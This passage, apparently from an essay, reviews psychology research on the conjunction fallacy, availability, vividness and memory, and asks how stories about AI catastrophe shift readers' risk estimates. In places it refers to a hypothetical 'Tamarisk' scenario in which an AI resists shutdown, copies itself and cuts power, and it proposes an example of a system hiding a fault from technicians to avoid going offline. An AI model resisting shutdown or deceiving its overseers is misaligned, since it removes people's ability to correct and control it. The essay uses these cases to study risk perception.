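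The word "probable" is a more serious problem. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) points out that "probable" can also mean plausible, believable or supported by the evidence in ordinary English and German. It argues that people who read a description of Linda assume the experimenter included it for a reason, so they choose a meaning of "probable" that makes the description useful. The mathematical meaning would make it irrelevant, because a feminist bank teller cannot be more probable than a bank teller, whatever Linda is like.

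Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to solve the Linda problem and then explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know it. Fifteen made the usual error, and only 7 of the group's 39 explanations were mathematical. In another experiment, the researchers first asked students how typical Linda was of a bank teller, a feminist or a feminist bank teller. This gave the students a use for the description before they reached the question about probability. Among those who did not have to think aloud, the error rate fell from 88% to 59%.

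The betting questions were meant to avoid confusion over the word "probable", since someone who wants to win money has a reason to choose the more likely event. Besides the Linda bet, Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students $25 if the sequence they chose came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence appears every time the longer one does, but 65% of the students bet on the longer one. Hertwig and Gigerenzer replied that people may have thought the bet was about the number of reds and greens in any order. On that reading, the longer sequence is the better bet, with an 8.2% chance against 4.1% for the shorter one.

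This objection applies less to the forecasting items, since an answer of 0.5% is hard to read as anything other than a probability. But asking for numbers does not guarantee that people will interpret the question mathematically. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 24 people to estimate the "probability" that a woman picked at random from 200 women like Linda belonged to each category, and 67% still broke the rule.

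The same ambiguity affects talk about AI. Someone who calls a takeover scenario "quite probable" may mean that it is coherent. They might give a much lower figure if asked how often they expect to be right about such claims.

### Counting people instead of judging probability

Errors become much less common when people estimate how many members of a group fit each description. In Tversky and Kahneman's health survey problem, 65% of students asked for percentages gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. That fell to 25% when students were asked how many of 100 men fit each description. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found a larger effect for Linda. With questions such as "How many of the 200 women are bank tellers?", none of 20 students made the error in one experiment and 3 of 23 did in another, compared with 82% to 88% when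 students ranked probabilities. They thought perhaps 30 percentage points of this difference came from asking for estimates instead of ranks.

These participants judged all the categories, so they could notice that one contained another. Daniel Kahneman argued that the error would return if each person judged only one. Ralph Hertwig replied that people might then read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone who belongs to either group, just as "friends and colleagues" covers people who are only one or the other. They tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They compared the disputed phrase with "bank tellers and are feminists", which Hertwig thought would remove the ambiguity. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar,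 Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people.

The table gives participants' average estimates of how many out of 100 people like Linda fall in each category. Some participants also judged other categories, such as high school teachers.

| Experiment | Other categories judged | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Bank tellers and are feminists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
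| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 3 | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman was surprised that the effect disappeared with Hertwig's wording in experiment 2. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity could not explain much of the results of experiments 1 and 3. They agreed that judging other categories encourages people to make comparisons, which makes the error more likely.

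The replication supports Kahneman on the ambiguity of "and". The effect appeared with both phrases, even though the replication used no other categories, a condition under which Hertwig's wording had previously reduced the effect. The effect sizes were 0.49 and 0.50 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call medium. But the same participants showed no effect when they read about James, a rebellious dropout from an artistic family. They estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him were Republicans, and that about 15 were Republicans and artists. This is possibly because James fitted his type less well. Participants thought that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists, but that only 36 of 100 people like James were artists. The Linda result therefore replicates, but it is a poor guide to how strongly an arbitrary detail will affect people.

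### Judging the evidence or the explanation

People may also be judging how strongly the evidence supports a detail. Tentori and colleagues (2013) argued for this in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, using inductive confirmation. Evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable. In one example, about a person with a degree in violin performance, people made more errors when the added detail was that the person gives music lessons than when it was that the person owns an umbrella. Almost anyone is likely to own an umbrella, but having a violin degree doesn't make it more likely.

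On this account, a detail makes a story more appealing when something the reader already knows supports it. A detail that is merely likely, such as rain in London during the blackout, should add little.

Later tests have given less clear results. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, asked 80 people for probabilities in five such problems and also asked how strongly the evidence supported each detail. Higher ratings of support went with higher probability estimates for the detail itself, but they found no significant link to the conjunction error. Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023), in *The conjunction fallacy*, argued that music lessons are relevant to a conversation about a violinist and umbrellas are not. When they made the added detail relevant without changing its probability or how strongly the evidence supported it, errors became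 more common. That result fits Hertwig and Gigerenzer's point that people expect an experimenter to tell them things for a reason.

The philosopher Stephan Hartmann has proposed that people asked for a probability judge explanatory power instead. An invasion of Poland would explain a break in relations very well, so forecasters might have rated the quality of that explanation. Readers who understand an AI scenario might do the same, in which case a high estimate would partly reflect how well the story explains the takeover.

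### Listing the ways an event could happen

A scenario narrows an event by adding conditions. Unpacking instead replaces a general description with a list of specific ways the event could happen. If the list ends with "or any other way", it covers the same possibilities as the general description, so people should assign both the same probability.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) tried to explain why it often doesn't in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, according to how much evidence each description brings to mind. The strength of that evidence is called its support, written s. When a person weighs description A against description B,

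P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory's central claim is that a general description has no more support than its separately named components combined, and usually less. If A covers two routes, A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub>, then s(A) ≤ s(A<sub>1</sub>) + s(A<sub>2</sub>), where s is support. Naming a route can remind people of it or make it seem more important.

Suppose a reader gives "AI takes over" a support of 2 and "AI does not take over" a support of 18. The reader's estimated probability of a takeover is 2/(2 + 18), or 10%. A writer then lists several ways a takeover could happen, which together have a support of 4, and the estimate rises to 4/22, or 18%. If the writer had instead listed ways to avoid a takeover, raising the support for "AI does not take over" from 18 to 30, the estimate would have fallen to 2/32, or 6%. With both lists, it would be 4/34, or 12%. Support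 theory therefore predicts that lists can make people more or less worried about AI, depending on which outcome the writer describes in more detail.

Tversky and Koehler asked students about causes of death in the United States. The students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the general estimate was 32%, while the estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. The true figures were about 92% natural and 8% unnatural. Listing specific causes, known as unpacking, raised both estimates, which brought the one for natural deaths closer to the truth and took the one for unnatural deaths further from it. So when unpacking raises an estimate of AI risk, no one can tell whether the estimate has improved without knowing the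 actual risk.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how people account for causes left off a list. They gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and vandalism, plus one for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8% of failures to the "other" branch. Another group saw the diagram without the starting system, ignition and vandalism branches. Going by the first group's answers, this group should have assigned 46.8% of failures to "other", but they assigned only 14%. They mostly redistributed the missing failures among the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics made the same error.

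A list of ways that AI could cause a catastrophe might make readers neglect the ways it leaves out. In the car study, people divided failures that had already happened among possible causes, so their answers had to add up to 100%. The results show that a list can distort people's judgments of the relative importance of causes, but not whether it changes how often they expect a car to fail.

In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Eric Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight. On average, people offered $14.12 for insurance against death from terrorism and $12.03 for insurance against death from any cause, although the broader policy also covered terrorism. Other people offered $10.31 for cover against mechanical failure. The average offers for the two narrow policies added up to about twice the offer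 for the policy that covered both risks. People may have thought of more ways to die when the question named a cause, but they may also have offered more because terrorism frightened them. The price people will pay reflects worry as well as perceived probability, so this study is weaker evidence about probability judgments than the forecasts are.

Unpacking can also lower an estimate. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004), Steven Sloman and colleagues compared general descriptions, such as death from disease, with lists that ended in a phrase like "or any other disease". Listing typical examples made little difference. When the list named atypical ones, such as pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, people gave a lower estimate than for disease in general. Apparently the list directed their attention to weak examples, and the closing phrase did not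 remind them of the strong ones. This contradicts the original version of support theory, in which unpacking could not reduce support.

An article that lists only exotic AI catastrophes might therefore make the overall risk seem smaller. Which examples seem typical depends on the reader. A security researcher may see the theft of a model's files as a typical start to a disaster, while someone who knows AI mainly from films expects robots.

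People may also judge an outcome to be less likely after learning the probability of each route to it. Earlier research found this effect and attributed it to a series of low numbers making the outcome seem unlikely. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalyzed the original data and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. Ingendahl and colleagues suspected that people had misread or mishandled the numbers. A reader who sees twenty routes to catastrophe with a 1% chance each may similarly fail to add them up, but this evidence does not suggest that most readers would.

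### From one added clause to a long scenario

Most of these experiments added a single clause to an event, while an AI scenario can run to many pages. Adding the California earthquake multiplied the students' estimate by about 1.4, but each step in a longer scenario may have a different effect, because steps can contradict each other and each one gives the reader another chance to object. If six steps did each have the earthquake's effect, they would multiply the estimate by nearly eight. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to produce conjunction errors, and warned that the results were not an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are.

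Readers who think carefully might make fewer errors, but the evidence is mixed. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) reports an experiment with 76 adults in which thinking aloud reduced conjunction errors in judgments about people but not in a game of chance with poker chips. Earlier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer found that thinking aloud on its own reduced errors about Linda only from 88% to 82%. Neither experiment resembles spending an hour with a detailed forecast and then arguing about it with colleagues.

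AI risk also differs from the topics of these experiments because some people already have a view on it. Few people have an opinion about Linda before they read about her, and probably few of the students had thought about the chance of a great flood in 1983. Someone who has put AI risk at 2% for years may keep that figure or adjust it only slightly after reading a detailed scenario. The between-subjects forecasts cannot show whether people do this, because nobody gave an estimate before reading the added cause.

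The forecasters who read about Poland judged the chance of both an invasion and a break in relations, but nobody then asked them how likely a break was from any cause. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because the important figure in the AI debate is usually the chance of catastrophe by any route, after someone has read about one of them. A reader whose estimate of that chance rises from 5% to 8% has not committed the conjunction fallacy and may have learned something. An experiment on this question would need to ask everyone for the same overall probability before and after reading. It would also need to give one group the scenario and the other a plain argument containing the same information, so that any difference between the groups came from the storytelling.

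## Experiments on imagining, recalling and picturing an event

The forecasters who read about Poland judged a narrower event than those who didn't. An event can also seem more likely when the claim stays the same but examples of it come to mind more easily.

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) reported ten studies of this effect in *Availability*. In one, people listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Afterward, 80 of 99 people wrongly said that the list had more names of the famous people's sex. Another group, asked to write down the names they remembered, recalled an average of 12.3 famous names and 8.4 of the others. The mistake about words beginning with R comes from the same paper. The researchers asked 152 people about R and four similar consonants, and 105 got most of the five wrong. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

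People make similar mistakes when they have to construct the examples themselves. Ten people can form 45 different committees of two and 45 of eight, because choosing eight members is the same as choosing two to leave out. Participants thought there were more committees of two, which are easier to picture because they overlap less. They also underestimated the number of committees of almost every size. People thinking about AI catastrophe also have to work out for themselves how it could happen, so they may miss many routes that are hard to construct.

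### Judging causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues looked for the same errors in judgments about real dangers. They showed 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, pairs of causes of death and asked which killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

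In another experiment, the researchers told students that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. The table shows the geometric means of 39 students' answers.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
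| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also gave higher estimates for dramatic causes than for quiet causes of similar frequency. Homicide and falls killed about the same number of people, but the students' estimate for homicide was more than three times as high. People usually have this comparison in mind when they say that the public overestimates dramatic dangers, but the estimate for homicide was still less than half the true figure. People can rank a vivid danger too high among other dangers while underestimating how many deaths it causes.

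The estimates also depended on the figure people were given first. Another group, told that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates for most causes. Their estimate for botulism was 88, still far too high.

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that newspapers were partly responsible. They went through 184 days of the local paper and found that it reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. It never mentioned a death from diabetes or breast cancer. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers on opposite coasts. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports a correlation of about 0.70 between these counts and people's estimates. When the researchers held the actual frequency of each cause constant, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.85 for the two newspapers. Slovic and colleagues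 warned that this did not prove that newspapers had misled anyone, because people's opinions about what is important may also influence what newspapers print. Yudkowsky cited the two higher figures in 2008 without this warning.

The link between news coverage and people's estimates has not replicated well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalyzed the original data along with the only two later studies that measured both media coverage and people's estimates for most of the same causes. One had 45 participants in Germany and the other 85 in Switzerland. In all three datasets, the media gave dramatic causes too much attention relative to their frequency, but people ranked these causes too high only in the original American data. Together, the datasets favoured the hypothesis of people having no such bias by about seven to one.

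Media coverage also predicted people's estimates only in the original data. In all three datasets, people gave higher estimates for causes of death they had come across in their own social circles. Pachur concluded that people may discount examples from the media when judging how common a danger is. The analysis compared only rankings, so it could have missed smaller errors. Pachur also allows that the media may still affect how risky something feels. The coverage is unbalanced, however. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs. what we usually die from* (2025) describes a comparison by Our World in Data, which found that the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News over-report homicide and under-report heart disease.

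Nobody has a friend or relative who died in an AI takeover, so people who rely on personal experience may conclude that the risk is small. Others may notice that personal experience is no help and rely on films and scenarios instead. The studies of causes of death cannot show which response is more common, because every cause on the list had killed people before.

### Imagining an outcome

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that when an event seems too unusual to compare with past cases, people try to construct a story that leads to it from the present. The event seems probable if they think of many such stories or an especially compelling one, and impossible or very unlikely if they can't think of a reasonable one. They also tend to think of simple stories in which most things stay the same. A chess player, for example, may treat the opponent's strategy as fixed while planning several moves ahead.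 Someone who imagines unplugging a dangerous AI system might similarly overlook what the system would do to prevent it.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that many people had felt an accidental nuclear war become more likely after seeing a film about one. They offered no data, but other psychologists soon tested the general idea. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. Earlier studies had asked people to explain an outcome, which makes them think about its causes. Carroll's result suggests that imagining an outcome can be enough to make it seem more likely. Imagining a victory provides no evidence about who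 will win, so any change it caused was a distortion.

Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found the same effect for personal events in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982). People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to think the event was more likely to happen to them. The researchers also visited householders who had not yet been offered cable television. About 47% of those who imagined enjoying it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about its benefits. This difference is weak evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, because imagining cable television may simply have made people want it more.

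Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini, Schwartzman and Reynolds (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. The symptoms were either easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle aches, or hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read the description, those who also tried to imagine having the disease thought they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to imagine, and less likely when they were hard to imagine.

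Asking people to picture an AI takeover could therefore lower their estimates. A reader who tries and gets stuck, as forum user clifford.banes did, may take the difficulty as a sign that a takeover is unlikely. A written scenario removes that difficulty by describing what to picture. If the reader's estimate then rises, part of the rise may correct an earlier underestimate.

Sherman and colleagues cite six earlier studies, including Carroll's and Gregory's, in which imagining or explaining an outcome made it seem more likely. The studies used different events and methods, so the effect is less likely to depend on one particular task. But all six were done before psychologists routinely registered their analyses in advance, so they are better evidence that imagination can affect estimates than of how large the effect is.

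### How easy recall feels

When examples come to mind easily, people usually think of more of them, so their judgments might depend on either the number of examples or how easy they feel to find. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated these explanations in *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991). They asked some people to recall six times they had behaved assertively, and others to recall twelve. Twelve examples are better evidence of assertiveness than six, but they are harder to think of. The people who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive, averaging 5.2 on a ten-point scale compared with 6.3 for those who recalled six. In a further experiment, the researchers played music and led people to believe that it affected how easily they could remember things. People who could blame the music for their difficulty no longer treated that difficulty as evidence about themselves.

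Later studies mostly support this finding but show a smaller effect. Evan Weingarten and J. Wesley Hutchinson (2018), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect on average. They estimated that correcting for selective publication of positive results would reduce it by up to a third. The feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the effect.

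This research suggests that the effect of a list of dangers depends on who writes it. Support theory predicts that readers who are given a list of ten ways AI could cause a catastrophe will usually raise their estimate of the risk. But if they have to come up with all ten themselves, the last few may be so hard to find that catastrophe seems less likely. Asking sceptics at a workshop to list as many routes as they can might therefore make them more sceptical, even if every route they list is plausible.

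### Dangers nobody remembers

Floods are the standard example of people underestimating a danger they haven't experienced. Yudkowsky notes that people refuse to buy flood insurance even when a subsidy makes it much cheaper than the risk would justify. They may have other reasons to refuse, such as expecting the government to compensate them, so this is only indirect evidence of how likely they think a flood is. Memory seems to affect purchases of earthquake insurance, which, according to Slovic and colleagues, rise sharply after an earthquake and then decline steadily as memories fade.

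Protection against small disasters can make this problem worse. Yudkowsky describes research by Ian Burton and colleagues on dams and levees, which make floods less frequent. People living behind them apparently feel safe and take fewer precautions. When a flood comes, it causes so much more damage that the average yearly damage rises. Similarly, if AI developers became very good at preventing minor accidents, people would have fewer failures to remember and might prepare less for a serious one.

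Leaving possibilities out of a description can also lower estimates of the overall risk. In a second study using their diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people who saw a shortened version gave a lower overall probability of failure than people who saw the full one. This is closer to the question about AI than most of the experiments on added detail, because everyone judged the same overall event. It suggests that a reader who knows only a few routes to catastrophe will give a lower estimate than one who knows many, but it doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

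Public discussion of a remote danger might make it seem more likely. In the 1970s, leading researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, warned that newly created organisms might escape and cause harm. They soon regretted the warning. Slovic and colleagues quote an account in which frightening scenarios received the most publicity and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The researchers' experience illustrates the possible effect, but nobody in that account measured the public's estimates of the danger before and after the discussion.

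For an unprecedented event such as an AI takeover, availability therefore predicts errors in both directions. People who can't think of a believable route will probably underestimate the risk. People who have just read a compelling story may overestimate it, especially for the route in the story. Tversky and Kahneman also expected a compelling scenario to make other scenarios harder to think of, particularly those with a different ending. A reader of the Tamarisk story might then think less about ways the engineers could succeed, and less about catastrophes in which no system copies itself.

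### Whether vivid messages persuade people

Many warnings about frightening stories assume that vivid messages are more persuasive. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that seeing a house on fire probably affects a person's estimate of the risk more than reading about a fire in the local paper. This seems reasonable, but the example doesn't isolate the effect of vividness, because someone who sees the fire also knows for certain that it happened and that it was nearby.

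In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed direct tests of whether vividness makes messages more persuasive, and found little evidence that it does. Messages with concrete, colourful language were usually no more persuasive than dull ones, and adding pictures did not reliably help. Stories about individual cases did often influence people more than statistics, but the two contain different information, so vividness may not explain the difference.

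Later reviews have been more favourable to vividness. Jérôme Blondé and Fabien Girandola combined the results of many experiments in *Revealing the Elusive Effects of Vividness* (2016) and found that vivid messages were somewhat more persuasive on average. Traci Freling and colleagues combined studies that compared anecdotes with statistics in *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (2020). Statistics generally had more influence, but anecdotes had more when the subject was emotionally engaging, as with a severe threat or a danger to the person's own health. AI catastrophe is a severe threat, so it could be one of the exceptions, but many people find it remote and abstract and may not feel strongly about it.

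These reviews mostly concern attitudes and intentions, not perceived probability, so they are a weak guide to how stories affect p(doom).

Vividness can also distract people from an argument. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly (1993), in *Vividness Can Undermine the Persuasiveness of Messages*, compared vivid and plain versions of the same message. The two versions were equally persuasive when the experimenters made people pay close attention. When people could let their attention wander, the vivid version was less persuasive, apparently because the colourful details drew attention away from the main points.

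The effect of vividness depends partly on which part of the message is vivid. Stephen Smith and David Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, found that vivid images helped people process a message when they fitted its argument, and interfered when they did not. In *Figural Vividness and Persuasion* (2011), Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues similarly found that making the central point vivid made a strong argument more persuasive, while making the background vivid did not help.

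The central point of the Tamarisk story is that a system trained to keep its jobs running has a reason to resist being switched off. A vivid account of the engineers discovering copies they cannot stop would draw attention to that point. A long description of people trapped in lifts during the blackout might be more memorable, but the reader could finish it without understanding why the system cut the power.

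### Imagining a different outcome

Telling people about these biases may not be enough to correct them. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave students 19 pairs of causes of death that earlier participants had misjudged badly, along with those participants' answers, and asked them to do better. They told one group how memory, imagination and news coverage might have caused the errors. On average, 53.8% of this group's answers were closer to the truth than the earlier ones, compared with 52.4% for a group that received no explanation. Warning readers that an AI scenario is not the most likely one, as Eisenpress does, may therefore have little effect on their estimates.

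Thinking about other outcomes seems to work better. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed studies in which people became more confident in an outcome after imagining or explaining it. He proposed that the task leads people to treat the outcome as true for a while, so they notice evidence that fits it, interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour, and stop looking for other possibilities. If he is right, people need to seriously consider a different outcome to break the effect.

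In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found, as earlier studies had, that people who explained one possible outcome came to think it more likely. The effect was weaker when they also explained a different outcome. The second outcome didn't have to be the opposite of the first, but explaining one that people found far-fetched did little to change their original judgment.

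Asking for too many alternatives can make the problem worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker gave people an account of a historical conflict and asked them to list either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. People asked for ten became more convinced that the actual result had been likely all along, apparently because they struggled to think of alternatives. This experiment concerned the past, but the same difficulty could affect forecasts.

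These findings suggest that someone who has read the Tamarisk story should work out one or two believable ways the engineers could keep control before estimating the risk. Someone who has read an optimistic account of AI development should do the same with ways it could go wrong. The choice of alternative probably matters, because imagining a different catastrophe may make the Tamarisk route seem less likely but gives the reader no reason to lower their estimate of catastrophe overall.

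## Experiments on whether examples help people understand and remember

People who ask for stories about AI catastrophe usually want readers to understand the argument and remember it a week later, as well as change their estimate of the risk. Experiments on memory and teaching provide some evidence that examples can help people understand and remember, but they also show that people can remember the wrong thing or learn a mistaken idea from an example.

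### What people remember a day later

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, tested how long the effects of stories and statistics on people's beliefs last. They told 985 people about three invented products, each with some positive and some negative reviews, and asked them to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. Every proportion of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting estimate was 50%.

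For one product, participants then saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they read a story consisting of a single review and six or seven sentences about the experience behind it. In one story, a rude waiter served stale fish to a customer named Justin. For the third product, they learned nothing more. Participants gave one estimate immediately and another a day later, and accurate answers improved their chance of winning $30.

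| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the estimate, immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average change still present a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Remembered which kind of information they got and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

The journal version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) reports that the effect of statistics faded by 73% in a day and that of stories by 32%. Only 7% of people could recall the exact statistic, while 45% mentioned details of the story.

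Graeber and colleagues attribute most of the gap to interference between similar memories. Review counts for different products are easy to confuse, but few people will confuse Justin's complaint about stale fish with one about another product. The gap grew when participants had to keep track of more products. Statistics also lasted better when people imagined a typical review while reading them, although this made no difference to their first estimate. A writer who wants readers to remember a forecast about AI could try attaching an image to the number.

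The result is less encouraging when a story and a statistic disagree. Suppose a story raises someone's estimate by 18.3 points and a statistic lowers it by 20.6, leaving it 2.3 points below where it started. If the two effects then fade as they did in the experiment, a day later the estimate is 6.7 points above the starting point, although the person has learned nothing new. Nobody in the experiment got both kinds of information about one product, so adding the effects is an assumption. The story described one review and the statistic summarized several, so this person has mostly kept the weaker evidence. Someone who reads the Tamarisk story alongside a forecast that such events are very unlikely might likewise remember the blackout but not the forecast.

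Stories can affect even people who know they should ignore them. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts' evaluations of an invented company were positive. Participants saw one analyst's recommendation, with or without a supporting story, and then learned that the analyst had been describing a different company. Their estimates should have returned to 50%, but they stayed about 1 point away after a recommendation alone and 4.2 points away after one with a story. Stories still had more effect than recommendations alone when participants knew before reading that the information was irrelevant. About a third of the extra effect appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them.

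Telling readers that an AI scenario is invented may therefore not remove all of its influence. Some of that influence may be warranted, because an invented scenario, unlike a report about the wrong company, can contain a sound argument. The extra effect disappeared when Musolff and colleagues replaced the stories with more neutral ones. A calmly written scenario might therefore keep the explanation and lose most of the unwarranted influence, though the experiment did not test understanding.

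People also seem to remember and understand longer texts better when they are stories. In *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, Mar, Li and colleagues (2021) combined results from 37 articles, covering 33,078 participants. On average, people remembered and understood stories better than essays by 0.55 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.79). The results varied a great deal, and some studies found that people did better with essays. Studies with less precise results tended to report larger benefits, which suggests that journals were more likely to publish findings in favour of stories.

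For AI risk, the comparison that matters is between a story and a plain explanation of the same idea. Only eight of the studies tried to match the content of the two texts. Their average effect was similar, at 0.57, but the confidence interval ran from a small disadvantage for stories to a very large benefit. Only four studies tested people after a delay, and their average effect was just as uncertain. *Vivid elements in Dutch educational texts* also reports mixed earlier findings on whether vivid material makes textbooks easier to understand or remember.

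### Using a story to solve a different problem

Someone who understands an argument can recognize it in a case that looks different. Gick and Holyoak tested this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) with a puzzle about a doctor treating a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

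Before seeing the puzzle, some students read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would explode under a large force but not under a small one, so the general sent small groups down different roads to arrive at the same time. To use this story, a student had to remember it, notice that it was relevant, match the army to the rays and the fortress to the tumour, and work out what dividing the army would mean for the doctor.

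Students had the most trouble noticing that an earlier story could help them solve a puzzle. In one experiment, 11 of 12 students solved the puzzle after a hint that the story might help, compared with 3 of 15 who got no hint. Both groups remembered the story equally well.

In later experiments, Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, gave some people two stories with the same solution. The second was about a fire chief who had a ring of people throw buckets of water at a blaze all at once. People who read both and described what the stories had in common solved the tumour puzzle more often than people who read only one. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, then tested whether adding the second story helped only when people compared the two.

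| What people did before the tumour puzzle | Solved it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Read no relevant story | 8–10% | Gick and Holyoak |
| Read one story, no hint | 20–41% | Gick and Holyoak |
| Read one story, with a hint to use it | 76–92% | Gick and Holyoak |
| Read two stories without comparing them, no hint | 16% | Catrambone and Holyoak |
| Read and compared two stories, no hint | 47% | Catrambone and Holyoak |
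| Read and compared two stories, then did an unrelated task for 30 minutes, no hint | 11% | Catrambone and Holyoak |
| Read and compared three stories with detailed questions, a week earlier, no hint | 74% | Catrambone and Holyoak |

Two different examples taught the principle better than one, but only when people compared them. Even then, the benefit disappeared after half an hour of unrelated work. When people compared the stories without guidance, they often picked out something irrelevant, such as a hero saving the day. The group that did well a week later had answered questions about the goals, obstacles and methods in the stories, including why the soldiers had to arrive at the same time. But the researchers had also reworded the puzzle to emphasize what it shared with the stories, and the experiment had only 23 people, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

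A teacher could do something similar with the Tamarisk story by adding a second example, such as a hospital scheduling system that hides a fault from technicians because the repair would take it offline. The students would explain what each system was trying to do, what threatened to stop it, and why avoiding a shutdown would help with many other goals. They might then recognize the same argument in a case about a trading program. Someone who had read only the Tamarisk story might miss it, thinking the story was about data centres.

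People can also learn a bad idea this way. In another of the 1980 experiments, Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to devise their own plans for the general. Of the 24 who suggested sending groups down a single road one after another, 10 went on to suggest spreading the doctor's ray treatment over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. This would not work, because the rays would still affect healthy tissue as much as the tumour. The instructions invited students to suggest even ideas they might later reject, so some may not have believed this one would work. Still, being able to apply the shutdown argument to new cases shows only that a reader has learned it, not that the argument is correct.

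A good example may also keep people from thinking of other possibilities. Students who used the general's story proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions to the tumour puzzle, compared with 2.12 for students who had read no story. In the first group, 2% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% in the second. This fits what Tversky and Kahneman expected, that a compelling scenario makes other scenarios harder to think of. A class that studies only the Tamarisk story may get better at spotting systems that resist being switched off, but worse at thinking of other dangers or of ways to prevent this one.

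### Details that get in the way

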